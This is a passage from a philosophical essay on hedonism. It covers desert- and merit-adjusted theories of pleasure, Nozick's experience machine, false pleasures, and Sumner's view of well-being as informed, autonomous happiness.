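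As Um states it, however, the principle limits each attitude separately. If a famous runner breaks her leg and three million people feel compassion for her, their compassion could add up to more good than the injury does harm, and it would then be good that she broke her leg. To avoid this, the principle would have to limit everyone's attitudes to the injury taken together.

Some philosophers go further than Hurka and say that a sadist's pleasure has no value even as pleasure. Hurka points out that they then have to treat this pleasure differently from compassionate pain. Compassion is good, but it still hurts, which is why people sometimes keep bad news from friends. If the goodness of compassion does not cancel the badness of the pain, it is not clear why the badness of malice should cancel the goodness of the pleasure. This is a good argument for treating the two cases alike, though someone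 who finds the sadist's pleasure wholly worthless may prefer to accept that they differ.

### Feldman's formula

Hurka adds the value of the attitude to the value of the pleasure. Another method keeps pleasure as the only good but adjusts how much each pleasure counts. The American philosopher Fred Feldman constructed several such theories. In *Pleasure and the good life*, Feldman (2004) works with attitudinal pleasure, so every pleasure has an object. He argues that some views usually considered hostile to hedonism are equivalent to forms of it. In one of his theories, desert-adjusted hedonism, the value of a pleasure depends on its amount and on how much its object deserves to have someone take pleasure in it.

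The simplest formula for this is V = A × M, where A is the amount of pleasure, M is the merit of its object, and V is what the pleasure adds to the person's life. The merit numbers here are only illustrations.

| What the person enjoys | Amount (A) | Merit (M) | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's success | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Counting blades of grass | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| A rival's broken leg | 10 | 0 | 0 |

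If the broken leg has a merit of 0, gloating over it is worth as much as dreamless sleep. Anyone who thinks gloating is worse can give the broken leg a merit of −0.5, which makes the hour worth −5. Then the more the man enjoys himself, the worse his hour becomes. On Hurka's account, by contrast, the malice can never be as bad as the injury, so a sufficiently intense pleasure will outweigh the malice.

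The woman who read the true message and the woman who read the mistaken one get the same score, because a friend's success is equally worthy of pleasure whether or not it has happened. To score them differently, we would also need to adjust for truth.

Even if the sensation from the electrode counts as the object of the man's pleasure, it is hard to say how much merit that sensation, or a hot bath, has. If we give such things a merit of 1, as a neutral starting point, an hour of electrical euphoria is worth twice as much as an equally pleasant hour of counting grass. That seems odd, since the man counting grass is at least taking an interest in something. If we give them less than 1, we have to say that a warm bath is worth less than the pleasure it gives.

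The deprived woman scores badly if she is content with her lot in life, because her lot is poor. The theory then counts her contentment as unfitting for much the same reason as the gloating, although she has wronged nobody and is making the best of what she has. A kinder description is that she is pleased about particular things in her life, such as her garden and her neighbours, which merit pleasure as much as anyone else's. Her score depends on which description is right, and the formula gives no way to decide.

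### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Derek Parfit suggested at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that hedonists and their opponents might each have seen half the truth. Perhaps pleasure has little value without worthwhile activities, and these activities have little value to someone who does not want or enjoy them, but the two together are very good. Hurka reads Mill's theory of higher pleasures this way. Several recent philosophers, including Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan, have defended the view that well-being consists in enjoying the good.

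The view is attractive because it explains why a joyless expert and a cheerful idler both seem to be missing something. However, *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo, 2020) shows that it is hard to state. The claim that a thing benefits someone if it is objectively good and she takes pleasure in it leaves open whether the thing, the pleasure or both benefit her, and Fanciullo argues that each answer has problems.

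On one version of this view, the good things themselves benefit us, but only when we enjoy them. Knowledge would then be good only for people who enjoy having it, even though the knowledge is the same either way and the pleasure adds no value of its own. Fanciullo finds it mysterious that pleasure should "unlock" the value of something else. A defender might compare knowledge to food, which nourishes only those who can digest it. But undigested food has only instrumental value, whereas knowledge is supposed to be good for its own sake.

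On a second version, pleasure benefits us, but only if its object is good. This solves the mystery, since it just counts one class of pleasures as the valuable ones. But then a man who spent fifty years happily counting blades of grass, and enjoyed nothing else, would be no better off than if he had never lived. Fanciullo makes the same point about a lifetime of pleasures based on illusion, which most of us would surely prefer to no life at all. A third version, on which pleasures and good things both benefit us but only in combination, has both problems.

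He therefore gives up the idea that the object must be good. On his theory, which he calls objective hedonism, every pleasure benefits the person to some extent, and benefits her more if it is more intense, lasts longer or has a better object. One could instead say that objective goods always benefit us, but more when we enjoy them. Fanciullo objects that a person may know that 6 + 10 = 16 without ever caring about it, and that this knowledge doesn't seem to make her life go any better. The example is a little unfair, because the knowledge is also trivial. It would be harder to say the same of a woman who understood the origin of species and was completely unmoved by it.

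Fanciullo argues that even vile pleasures are worth something by asking us to compare not existing with an eternity of the most intense pleasure, all of it taken in torturing babies. He thinks this eternity will always seem better for the person who has it. If so, the best explanation is that each moment of it is at least slightly good for him. But someone who gives vile objects a negative merit will say that this life gets worse the longer it lasts, and will deny that it is better for anyone than not existing. The example therefore illustrates the disagreement more than it resolves it. It is more convincing for harmless pleasures, since hardly anyone would choose not existing over an eternity of those.

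### Who sets the scale

Every version of the view needs a ranking of the objects of happiness. Aristotle relied on the good man for this, and held that what seems pleasant to him really is pleasant. This is not much help if we can recognise good people only by what they enjoy. Good people might also disagree with one another, as might Mill's experienced judges.

Hurka has a better answer in the case of malice, because his rule is based on values that people already accept. Under it, if pain is evil, pleasure in someone's pain is also evil, and this conclusion doesn't require a theory of good taste. Even Bentham accepted that pain is bad, although he did not accept the rule about attitudes.

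The same method gives little reason to object to trivial pleasures. A blade of grass is neither good nor evil, so on Hurka's rule an interest in it should be neither good nor evil, and the pleasure of counting grass keeps its full value as pleasure. Hurka also holds that our attitudes should be in proportion to the value of their objects, so there would be something wrong with a man who cared more about his lawn than about his children. But the fault would be in how the man divides his concern, so the criticism would not apply to a childless man who loved both his friends and his lawn.

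To rank counting blades of grass below doing geometry, we need a standard of worth for activities. Hurka suggests that the most valuable knowledge covers a great deal and explains many other things, as a law of physics does, and that the most valuable achievements involve complex goals that extend across time and across people. This reasonably explains what makes an intellectual or political achievement impressive. But if we use it to judge what merits enjoyment, it oddly implies that reforming the tax code merits more than splashing in the sea with a small child, because the reform is far more complex. Hurka can reply that a loving relationship also involves thorough knowledge of another person and goals that last for years, but it is hard to believe that this is why splashing with the child is worth enjoying.

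Displeasure raises a further difficulty. If pleasure in trivial things counts for less, we might expect distress over trivial things to count for less too. But when a child is inconsolable about a lost balloon, an adult may think her misery is out of proportion, yet nobody thinks it is less bad for her because it is only about a balloon. If triviality does not make misery less bad, a defender of the view has to explain why it makes joy less good.

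### Deserved happiness

Immanuel Kant focused on whether a person deserves to be happy. Near the beginning of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that an impartial spectator could never be pleased to see someone without a good will enjoying uninterrupted prosperity. He concludes that a person seems to need a good will even to be worthy of happiness.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross compared two imaginary worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous people are happy and the vicious people are miserable, while in the other it is the reverse. He thought hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first world much better.

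A quantitative hedonist has to say that the two worlds are equally good. Suppose that each contains one virtuous person and one vicious person, and that one of them has 10 units of pleasure while the other has 10 units of pain. The total is 0 either way. To get Ross's result, we can adjust each amount for what the person deserves. Suppose that deserved pleasure and undeserved pain count for one and a half times their amount, while undeserved pleasure and deserved pain count for half. The first world, where the virtuous person has the pleasure, is then worth 15 − 5 = 10, and the second, where the vicious person has it, is worth 5 − 15 = −10.

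Feldman accepts this kind of adjustment for the value of worlds but not for the value of lives. This distinction seems right, because Ross's comparison depends on happiness being good for vicious people. We object to the second world because vicious people do so well in it while better people suffer. If the murderer's thirty years among his roses did him no good, he would not be getting away with anything, and Kant's spectator would have no prosperity to be displeased about.

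How the adjustment should work is less clear. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) distinguishes several readings. On one, the adjustment depends on how closely what people get fits what they deserve. On another, it depends on how deserving they are, and a third reading combines the two. Suppose a decent man deserves 10 units of pleasure and gets 10, while a saint deserves 100 and also gets 10. The decent man's pleasure should receive the larger bonus if fit matters, since he gets exactly what he deserves, but the saint's should if merit matters.

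The view must also cover deserved pain. Hurka thinks that the right response to a just punishment is sombre, because the pain is good as deserved but still evil as pain. If wickedness made the pain purely good, the right response would be simple pleasure. Undeserved pleasure could likewise be good as pleasure and bad as undeserved. Others hold that vice destroys the value of the pleasure altogether, which is closer to Kant's remark. The view that the pleasure is still partly good fits better with the thought that the murderer is getting away with something.

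Desert does not help to rank the five hours, because the five people are similar in character. Desert depends on a person's character, whereas merit belongs to the object the person enjoys. A saint can enjoy something trivial, and a murderer can be delighted by a friend's success. A theory that adjusts the value of happiness for both will discount a habitual gloater's pleasure twice, once because of what he enjoys and again because enjoying it has made him a worse person.

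### Whether this is still hedonism

Feldman maintains that his adjusted theories are forms of hedonism for the reason Fletcher gave in defence of Mill, that pleasures and pains remain the only things with value of their own. Critics reply that hedonism's guiding idea was also that more pleasure makes a life better and that nothing else does, whereas an adjusted theory needs a standard of merit that has nothing to do with how much pleasure anyone feels. Feldman can partly answer this by pointing out that attitudinal pleasures include their objects. A pleasure's object is then one of its internal features, and the theory can say that the pleasure's value depends only on what it is like in itself. But this covers only what the pleasure is about, not why its object is unworthy. When someone gloats over another person's broken leg, the injury is an unworthy thing to enjoy because it hurts, which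 is not a feature of the gloating. Someone who has only ever enjoyed such injuries might not see the force of that reason.

Adjusting for what people deserve takes the theory further from Bentham. In the example of the two worlds, the lives in each add up to 0, yet one world is worth 10 and the other −10, so the value of a world is no longer the sum of the values of the lives in it. An ordinary hedonist can compare two outcomes by asking how everyone feels. Someone who accepts the adjustments must also know what each person is happy about and what sort of person he is, and this difference matters more than whether we still call the theory hedonism.

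### A good life or an admirable one

Perhaps the view confuses a life that is good for the person with one that other people admire. Feldman has some sympathy with adjusting the value of a pleasure for the worth of its object, but he does not use this theory to evaluate lives, because he suspects that those who find it attractive are projecting their own tastes onto the people in the examples. A philosopher would be bored by counting grass and disgusted by gloating, but the men in the examples are not.

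Hurka's numerical example illustrates how the confusion could arise. If an attitude can be worth half as much as its object, then someone who virtuously pursues 10 units of pleasure for another person gains 5 units of virtue. Hurka concludes that this person's own life is better than if she had taken 1 unit of pleasure for herself. We can agree that she has acted well and that the world contains more good as a result. But if she gave up a concert to help a stranger and felt no satisfaction about it, we would naturally call this a sacrifice, and a sacrifice is supposed to leave the person who makes it worse off.

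Feldman proposes a test for separating the two kinds of judgement. A parent looks at her newborn child in the crib and wishes, out of love alone, for a life that will be good for him. She may well hope that he becomes a scientist rather than a man who counts grass. But if she then learns that he would be mildly content as a scientist and blissfully happy counting grass, love might lead her to choose the grass, even though it would give her less to be proud of. The test is less helpful with malice. She will certainly hope that he does not grow up to enjoy other people's pain, but that may be because she cares about those people and wants a son she can be proud of. It is much harder to tell whether she would hope so for his sake if his gloating never hurt anyone and he never regretted it.

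## The view that happiness must rest on what is real

The woman who read the mistaken message was pleased about something good, and she deserved her happiness as much as anyone. If her hour of happiness was worth less than that of the woman whose friend really got the job, the only remaining explanation is that her own friend didn't get it.

### Plato's false pleasures

Plato discusses pleasures of this kind in the *Philebus*, where Socrates argues with Protarchus, who defends hedonism and doubts that a pleasure can be false. In *A Story of Corruption*, Proios sets out Socrates' answer, in which he compares the mind to a book. A scribe writes down what a man judges to be so, and a painter illustrates the words. Suppose the man wrongly expects to become rich. He pictures himself delighting in heaps of gold, and the picture pleases him now. Since the judgement is false, so is the picture, and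 Socrates concludes that the pleasure is false too.

The man may still really be pleased, since a false pleasure can be a pleasure just as a false belief is a belief. But then it is unclear why falsity should make a pleasure worse. Protarchus raises this objection, saying that bad pleasures are bad because of some other badness that comes with them. Socrates puts the question off, and Proios thinks Socrates needs a further argument to persuade Protarchus.

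Socrates next describes pleasures that are false because they seem larger than they are. He treats bodily pleasure as a process in which the body returns to its natural condition, as when a parched man drinks. On Proios's reading, the man perceives this process, and if he is also in pain, he may perceive the process as larger than it is. The violent pleasures that make people jump and shout are like this. Socrates can therefore explain why people become hedonists, since the pleasures that impress them most seem larger than they are.

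The argument depends on measuring a pleasure by the bodily process. If we measure it by how good the experience feels, a drink that feels wonderful is a large pleasure, however little water the man has swallowed. Socrates may still be right that people forget to subtract the pain that accompanies a pleasure. If the drink is worth 8 and the man's remaining thirst −5, he is only 3 units better off than if he felt nothing, though he may remember an 8. But Bentham would correct that mistake too, and it does not depend on whether the object of the pleasure is real. The woman with the mistaken message is more like the man with the imaginary gold than the thirsty man.

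### Nozick's machine and the deceived husband

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out briefly to pick the next two. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there. Nobody outside needs her, because everyone else can plug in too.

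Nozick expects most of us to refuse, and most people in surveys do, though their answers vary with the wording. He suggests that we want to do things, not just experience doing them. He thinks we also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. His third reason is that the machine limits us to a world no deeper than people can construct. He then imagines improvements, including a machine that turns us into whoever we would like to be and one that produces in the world whatever results we would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because they live our lives for us.

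In a later version (1989), Nozick describes someone who is proud of her art and happy with her family. Her friends and the critics snicker at her work behind her back, her partner has secret affairs and her children detest her, but she never finds out. He says few of us would want such a life for our children.

Readers disagree about what Nozick's argument is. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, wonders whether Nozick's original four paragraphs work as a Rorschach test. Berkovski gives a clear version of the argument, which also applies to the case of a husband who never discovers his wife's infidelity. A hedonist could dispute each step.

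| Step | How a hedonist might deny it |
|---|---|
| If hedonism is true, people with the same pleasures and pains are equally well off. | Apply this only to people who meet a further condition, such as being well informed. |
| Pleasures and pains are states of mind. | Treat the real object of a pleasure as part of the pleasure. |
| If welfare depends only on states of mind, a deception that nobody detects makes nobody worse off. | Hold that seeing a building and seeing a perfect replica are different states of mind. |
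| But the deceived husband is worse off than an equally happy husband with a faithful wife. | Deny that he is worse off, and explain why he seems to be. |

If all four steps are true, hedonism is false. Denying either of the first two steps makes welfare depend on something besides how people feel. The reply about replicas does the same, because it counts the building itself as part of the pleasure. A hedonist who keeps the simple view that welfare depends only on how people feel must therefore deny that the husband is worse off.

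One way to do this is to call the example unrealistic, because in practice affairs come to light, or the wife behaves differently and the marriage suffers. Berkovski answers that life is short and some illusions last until death, and that we can imagine such cases without science fiction.

Silverstein objects that Nozick uses the word "matter" ambiguously. If it matters to me whether it rains today, I merely have hopes about the weather, but if I say that philosophy is all that matters in life, I may be making a claim about what is good for people. Silverstein accepts that reality matters to us in the sense that we care about it, but denies that this shows reality makes our lives go better. Nearly everyone wants to be rich, for example, yet people can live well without wealth.

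The objection works against anyone who argues from what we want to what is good for us. But in 1989 Nozick explicitly declined to argue that way. He said that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. His case therefore rests on the judgement that the deceived person is worse off, not on a theory of desire.

### Counting false pleasures for less

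Suppose that judgement is right. We might then ask how much worse off the husband is. Berkovski states a rule, adapted from Feldman, that discounts a pleasure if its object is not actual. If I is the intensity of the pleasure and W is what it adds to the person's welfare, then:

- W = I if the object is actual
- W = n × I if the object is not actual, where n is above 0 but well below 1

The rule may be a good one whether or not it still counts as hedonism.

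Let n be 0.2. The joy at the real success is still worth 10, and the joy at the false report is worth 2. Suppose the deceived husband has 30 units of pleasure in a typical week, 20 in his wife's devotion and 10 in his cooking and garden. The week adds 20 × 0.2 + 10 = 14 units to his welfare, while a husband with the same feelings and a faithful wife gets 30. This seems reasonable for a man who has lost a lot but not everything.

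The rule favors entering the machine if it offers enough pleasure. If a woman's life outside gives her 30 units of true pleasure a week, a machine that gives her more than 150 units of false pleasure makes her better off. With a lower n, the machine must give her more, but only n = 0 rules it out entirely, and then a lifetime of happy illusion is no better than a coma. The rule also can't make a false pleasure bad. Berkovski imagines a tennis fan who is thrilled to shake Roger Federer's hand but has actually met a lookalike. He suggests that the adjusted value of the fan's pleasure might be close to zero or even negative, but it can't be negative if n is above 0.

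Like the discount for trivial pleasures, this one is hard to extend to distress. Suppose a hospital wrongly tells a mother that her son has died and corrects the mistake a day later. A matching discount would reduce her grief from −50 to −10, but nobody would think her day was less terrible for her because the news was false.

### The food or the taste

Berkovski tests the rule on a man who loves cheesecake and hates chicken. A cook serves him a dessert that looks and tastes just like cheesecake but is made of chicken. He enjoys it very much and later learns the truth. He may feel sick when he hears, but his disgust cannot reduce the pleasure he had while eating it.

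A defender of the rule can agree that the pleasure was as great as it seemed, and claim only that it added less to the man's welfare. The man who pictures his future gold enjoys the thought today, but whether his pleasure counts in full depends on whether he eventually gets the gold, so we may have to wait to find out. That is odd, though perhaps no odder than not knowing today whether a lottery ticket will win.

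The more serious question is what the man with the dessert was enjoying. His pleasure was false if he was pleased to be eating cheesecake, but not if he was enjoying the taste, which he really did experience. Berkovski points out that someone can be wrong about what is causing a taste, but not about whether he is enjoying it. Most people probably enjoy both the taste and the thought of what they are eating. If 8 of the man's 10 units were for the taste and 2 for the thought of cheesecake, the dessert was worth 8 + 2 × 0.2 = 8.4. The tennis fan cares nothing for the feel of the handshake, so the discount applies to all 10 of his units and leaves 2.

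The answer therefore depends on how we divide a pleasure among its objects, which is hard to do. Asking whether the person would still feel the pleasure if he knew the truth does not settle it. The man who cannot stand chicken might stop enjoying even the taste if he knew what he was eating, but this would not show that he had been enjoying something other than the taste. His belief may have helped cause his pleasure without being part of its object.

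The deceived husband presents the same problem. A hedonist can say that he enjoyed the long walks and his wife's jokes, and that both were real. Nozick would reply that he enjoyed them because he thought she loved him, but that could again be a remark about what caused his enjoyment. A more convincing reply is that part of what pleased him, perhaps the largest part, was being loved.

### What the rule leaves alone

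If pleasure in an experience itself can't be false, the euphoria from the surgeon's electrode still counts for 10 under the rule. If the man takes pleasure in the sensation itself, the object of his pleasure is real. If his pleasure has no object, there is no object that could be unreal.

The gloating also keeps its full value, because the rival really has broken his leg. The rule would discount it only if the news were wrong. The deprived woman's lot is real too, so her contentment keeps its full value unless it is partly pleasure in something untrue, such as a belief that nobody like her could learn to read. With n at 0.2, the joy at the false report gets 2 and the other four hours get 10 each. People who complain of unreal happiness usually have the electrode in mind as well as the lie, but this rule discounts only the happiness that depends on the lie.

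It also doesn't exclude the pleasures of a simpler experience machine. Nozick's original machine supplies the experience of writing a novel, and the user's pleasure in having written one is false because there is no novel. A machine that supplied only warmth, delicious tastes and euphoria would deceive nobody, so by this standard its pleasures would count in full. Many people who refuse the first machine would refuse this one too. Anyone who wants to discount its pleasures as unreal must restrict what may *cause* a pleasure, as well as what a pleasure may be about.

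### Which causes to exclude

The crudest restriction, which would exclude pleasures that come from chemicals or electricity, fails for medicine that treats depression. The man whose drug let him delight in his sister's exam results was right about the exams and right to be glad. If his pleasure counts for less because of the drug, so does every pleasure he has while he takes it, possibly for years. It would be more accurate to say that his illness had stopped him from responding to good news and that the drug restored his ability to do so. Nozick mentions that some people see psychoactive drugs as "local experience machines" and others as avenues to a deeper reality, but an antidepressant that works well is neither.

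A better restriction starts from Nozick's idea that knowing involves tracking the facts. We could require that a pleasure track its object, meaning that the person would not have felt it if the object had been absent. The brother's delight passes this test if he would not have been delighted to hear that his sister had failed. If a drug made him equally delighted by any news, his delight would fail the test, which seems right, since he would be closer to mania than to health. The joy of the woman with the mistaken message also fails, because she felt it although her friend had not got the post.

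Electrical euphoria is a harder case. It would come whatever else was happening in the world, but it does track the current, since it stops when the surgeon switches the current off, much as the pleasure of a hot bath stops when the water goes cold. If we say that a pleasure must track what it is *about*, and that the euphoria is about nothing, then the euphoria fails the test, but so does the cheerfulness of someone who wakes on a spring morning feeling well for no particular reason. If we accept that cheerfulness because its causes are natural, we are back to excluding electricity, and with it the pleasure a deaf woman takes in hearing her daughter's voice through an electrode in her inner ear. We could accept her pleasure because the implant lets her perceive something outside her, but the spring cheerfulness would again fail that test.

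I doubt that any restriction on causes will exclude only the electrode. Its euphoria may be bad for reasons other than unreality, or bad only as a way of life. Nozick himself allows that pleasures from the machine might be quite acceptable in limited doses.

### Shared virtual worlds

Nozick's machine is distressing partly because the person in the tank is alone. In 1989 he considered a version in which everyone floats in the same tank and shares a coordinated illusion. He thought this might be less objectionable but was still objectionable, because we also want what we share to be real.

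Crisp disagrees in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*. He imagines a virtual world in which people meet, make their own choices and get things done. Friendships there might be as deep as anywhere else. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro might be as much of an achievement as climbing the real one, since the climber doesn't control the mountain and needs the same planning and skill. Crisp doubts that whether something is real or virtual matters to well-being at all, although he notes that a hedonist who thinks it does could hold that only "pleasure in the real world" has value.

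A rule against pleasures that a computer produces would be as crude as the one against chemicals, and would discount a grandmother's pleasure in a video call. The rule about truth works better. A climber who knows her mountain is virtual, and is pleased to have reached the top, is pleased about something that happened. If she thinks she is in Tanzania, her pleasure in being there is false, but her pride in not giving up and her pleasure in the company of the friend who climbed with her are still true. A commenter on Crisp's post suggests a similar condition, that people in a virtual world must be able to find out that it is virtual and to check facts within it as easily as they could outside.

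Nozick's remaining complaint is that a constructed world is shallow. That may be true of particular worlds, but people also constructed chess, and players still find things in it that its inventors never imagined. A constructed world seems to offer most of what Nozick feared losing if it includes other people who are free to choose. His objection is much stronger against the solitary tank, because the novel a person seems to write there and the friends they seem to make do not exist.

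### Two lives that feel the same

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals used to present hedonism as certainly false because of Nozick's example, until experiments in the 2010s raised doubts about the example. People might refuse to plug in because they fear change or don't trust the machine. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, avoids such worries by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike from beginning to end, one in the real world and one in the machine, instead of asking whether anyone would plug in. If the real life is higher in welfare, and hedonism implies that it isn't, then hedonism is false. Lin claims only that this gives us some reason to reject hedonism.

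The argument also avoids Silverstein's objection about what "matters", because it concerns how well the two lives go and not what anyone wants. Shelly Kagan had already given an argument of this form, about a businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife has cheated on him, that his children were nice to him only to borrow the car, and that his partner has been robbing the firm. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) suspects that our reaction to this case is partly disgust at how these people treat him, and partly disbelief that he never noticed. The example of the woman with the mistaken message should provoke neither reaction, since nobody lied to her and there was nothing to notice. Many people will think her loss smaller than the businessman's, which suggests that Buscicchi is at least partly right.

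A more general objection is that choosing reality in this comparison requires no sacrifice. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) give both lives 7 out of 10 for experience, and give the real life 9 for reality and the machine life 1. You should therefore prefer the real life unless you are completely certain that reality has no value. Suppose a hedonist values the experience in each life at 70 units and is 95 per cent sure that nothing else counts, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that contact with reality is worth another 10. The real life then has an expected value of 70 + 0.05 × 10 = 70.5, so she prefers it while remaining almost certain that hedonism is true. Buscicchi compares this to offering someone either a house or the same house with health insurance. Everyone will take the insurance, but we learn only that it might be worth something.

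Weijers and Nicholls add that the same method would count against other theories. Someone might believe, for example, that a life goes well only if the person living it gets what she wants. If she had to choose between a happy life and a miserable one in which equally many desires were satisfied, she would be foolish not to pick the happy one, whatever her theory.

This is a good objection to treating people's *choices* between the two lives as evidence. But Lin asks which life is better, and someone can take a free bonus without believing it is worth anything. The hedonist in the example should say only that the real life might be better. Weijers and Nicholls think that choosing a life and judging it better are usually the same, and Buscicchi adds that quick judgements tend to favour more over less. They may be right about most people, who don't separate the two questions. Someone who separates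 them carefully and still judges the deceived person's life to be worse has a reason to reject hedonism that the free bonus does not explain.

Even then, we can't learn from the comparison how much reality is worth. If n were 0.99, the joy at the real success would still be better than the joy at the false report, by 10 to 9.9. To find a value for n, we have to compare a smaller joy at something real with a larger joy at something false. Weijers and Nicholls propose comparing a very pleasant life in the machine with a slightly pleasant life outside it, and asking people to rate how good each was for the person who lived it. We can do the same with a single hour. If 6 units of joy at a real success seem as good for the woman as 10 units of joy at a false report, then n is 0.6. Someone who would rather she had the 10 false units than 9 true ones puts n above 0.9, and will seldom disagree with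 a hedonist about other cases.

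## The view that happiness must be informed and the person's own

A rule that discounts every false pleasure by the same fraction ignores how much the person cares about the truth. One husband would be devastated to learn of his wife's affair, while another might not mind much and still say he'd had twenty good years. L. W. Sumner, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks this difference affects how well each man's life is going. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that well-being consists in authentic happiness, meaning happiness that is both informed and autonomous.

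### Satisfaction by one's own standards

Sumner uses "happiness" to mean satisfaction with one's life, as this section does. Mathison explains in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018) that a satisfied person both judges that her life is going well and feels good about it. She can be satisfied with her whole life or with part of it, such as her work.

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) recalls that his legs hurt badly after his first marathon, but that he would have felt cheated without the pain because it reminded him of what he had done. He concludes that how a sensation feels is a separate question from how much it matters to the person. He also thinks that hedonists take decisions away from people. Hedonists who define pleasure as a sensation tell people that they must always prefer more of it, and those who define it as any experience a person likes tell people not to care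 whether the experience is an illusion. Sumner would let people decide both matters by their own priorities.

He does not conclude from this that a good life consists in getting what one wants. People want things to happen in distant places or after their deaths, and he doubts that such events benefit someone who never hears of them. He therefore holds that something can be good for a person only if it is connected in some way with her experience.

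### The information test

In 1992 Sumner considered something close to simply requiring that happiness be based on truth. On this proposal, a man enjoys a game of tennis only if he is really playing, not floating in a tank. In his book, Sumner asks instead how the person would judge her life if she knew the facts. As Mathison explains, her happiness counts for less to the extent that learning the facts would change her judgment, even if she never learns them. If learning them would not change it, her happiness counts in full.

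Suppose both husbands rate their marriages at 9 out of 10. If they knew about the affairs, the first would rate his at 2 and the second at 8. On Sumner's test, the first marriage adds 2 to the husband's well-being and the second adds 8. Sumner's own example is his loss of faith. He believed in God as a young man, and when he stopped believing, he did not decide that those years had gone badly for him.

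Berkovski states the condition more formally. Some of a person's beliefs are so important to her that, if she believed the opposite, she would no longer think her life was going well. She is sufficiently informed if all of these beliefs are true. This definition sensibly allows for trivial mistakes, but it considers each belief separately. A man might still think his life was going well if he lost faith in either his wife or his business partner, but not if he lost faith in both. He would then count as sufficiently informed even if both were cheating him.

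Another difficulty is that if the first husband's marriage was already worth only 2 to him, finding out about the affair makes him no worse off. Mathison imagines such a man telling his story to a bartender, who assures him that he has lost nothing by learning the truth. Mathison suggests adjusting the value only halfway, so that the marriage is worth 5.5 until the husband finds out and 2 afterwards. The discovery then makes him worse off, as it should, but it is hard to see why the adjustment should be exactly half.

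The test can also raise the rating of a person's well-being. Tina comes fourth in an Olympic race and is happy with that. She doesn't know that the three runners ahead of her are about to lose their medals for doping, which would make her overjoyed. Sumner told Mathison that his theory adjusts upwards in such cases, so it rates Tina's well-being higher because of a joy she has not felt. It would be better to let information lower the value of the satisfaction a person actually has, but not raise it. That would also fit Sumner's claim that benefits must be connected with experience. Mathison thinks the case of the deceived husband already conflicts with this claim, since his well-being is lower although he feels no different. But Sumner can answer that experience is necessary for a benefit but not sufficient.

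### Contentment with too little

Some people know the facts about their lives and are content with far less than they should have. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted by Mathison, describes beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering in order to survive. He thinks it a deep ethical mistake to conclude that they have lost little. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compares such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this unnoticed adjustment from a deliberate decision to want less, such as a Stoic might make. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for less than men earned for easier work and accepted this as the way things were.

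In other cases, someone else arranges the person's contentment. Mathison imagines a woman who was brought up to believe that worship is the only real source of happiness and that she should feel guilty about enjoying anything else. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions its citizens from before birth to love the work it has chosen for them.

These people can pass the information test. Jayamma knew what the men earned, and a loyal citizen of Huxley's state might hear all about his conditioning and approve of it. Sumner therefore adds that the standards by which a person judges her life must be her own. She can decide that the truth doesn't matter to her, but she can't waive the requirement of autonomy in the same way, because if she says she doesn't mind that others chose her values, she may be saying so only because of the values they chose.

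Of the five hours of equal pleasure, only the deprived woman's contentment clearly fails this condition. The joy at the false report is worth whatever the woman who felt it would think it was worth if she knew the truth. The pleasures of the electrode and the gloating count in full if the men would endorse them. Sumner's view therefore explains what is wrong with trained contentment better than a rule about truth does, but it gives no reason to object to the pleasure of a man who has thought carefully about his malice and is pleased with it.

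### Two tests of autonomy

We can test whether an attitude is someone's own by looking at how she came to have it. Values she acquired through threats, conditioning or a lack of alternatives would fail. Or we can ask whether she would stand by the attitude if she thought critically about it and where it came from. On Berkovski's reading, Sumner begins with the history of a person's values but finally relies on her capacity for reflection, because everyone's surroundings shape their values to some extent.

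Suppose Ruth grows up in a closed religious community that punishes questions. At twenty she leaves, goes to university, reads about how such communities raise girls, and lives among people who think her upbringing was a disgrace. At thirty she goes back because she has decided the life suits her. Her love of that life began in indoctrination, so it fails the test of history, but it passes the test of reflection. If a man drifted into gambling without pressure, but despises his pleasure in it whenever he thinks about it, his pleasure passes the test of history and fails the test of reflection.

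The test of reflection seems right about both of them. The test of history also rules out too much. A pianist who loses the use of one hand might give up her hope of a concert career and, after some bad years, find that she loves teaching. Her expectations would have fallen because her options shrank, as the labourer's did, but few people would call her happiness inauthentic. We might say that the labourer's poverty is unjust and the pianist's injury is not. That is a good reason to treat their circumstances differently, but it relies on a standard of justice that may not be part of either person's outlook, and Sumner wants to judge people's lives by their own standards.

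But reflection can be manipulated too. A cult could require its members to examine their values every evening, while supplying all the arguments and making them ashamed of doubt. The members would sincerely endorse their lives. Asking whether they also endorse the way they reflect doesn't help, since the cult can teach them to endorse that too. The same problem arises with AI systems that change what people endorse.

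A better answer is to consider the history of the person's ability to reflect rather than the history of her values. Ruth heard the other side, had time to think and could have stayed away. The cult's members had none of these advantages. This approach combines the best of the two tests and avoids an endless series of endorsements. But somebody has to decide what counts as a fair chance to reflect, and the cult's leader and Ruth's university friends will disagree about that.

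A person who has had a fair chance to reflect could still end up endorsing anything. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions of authenticity commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Sumner might accept the description, since he rejects objective standards of happiness as "patronizing and puritanical". Someone who thinks a life of servitude is bad even for a person who chose it freely and thoughtfully will need a different theory.

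### People without a verdict of their own

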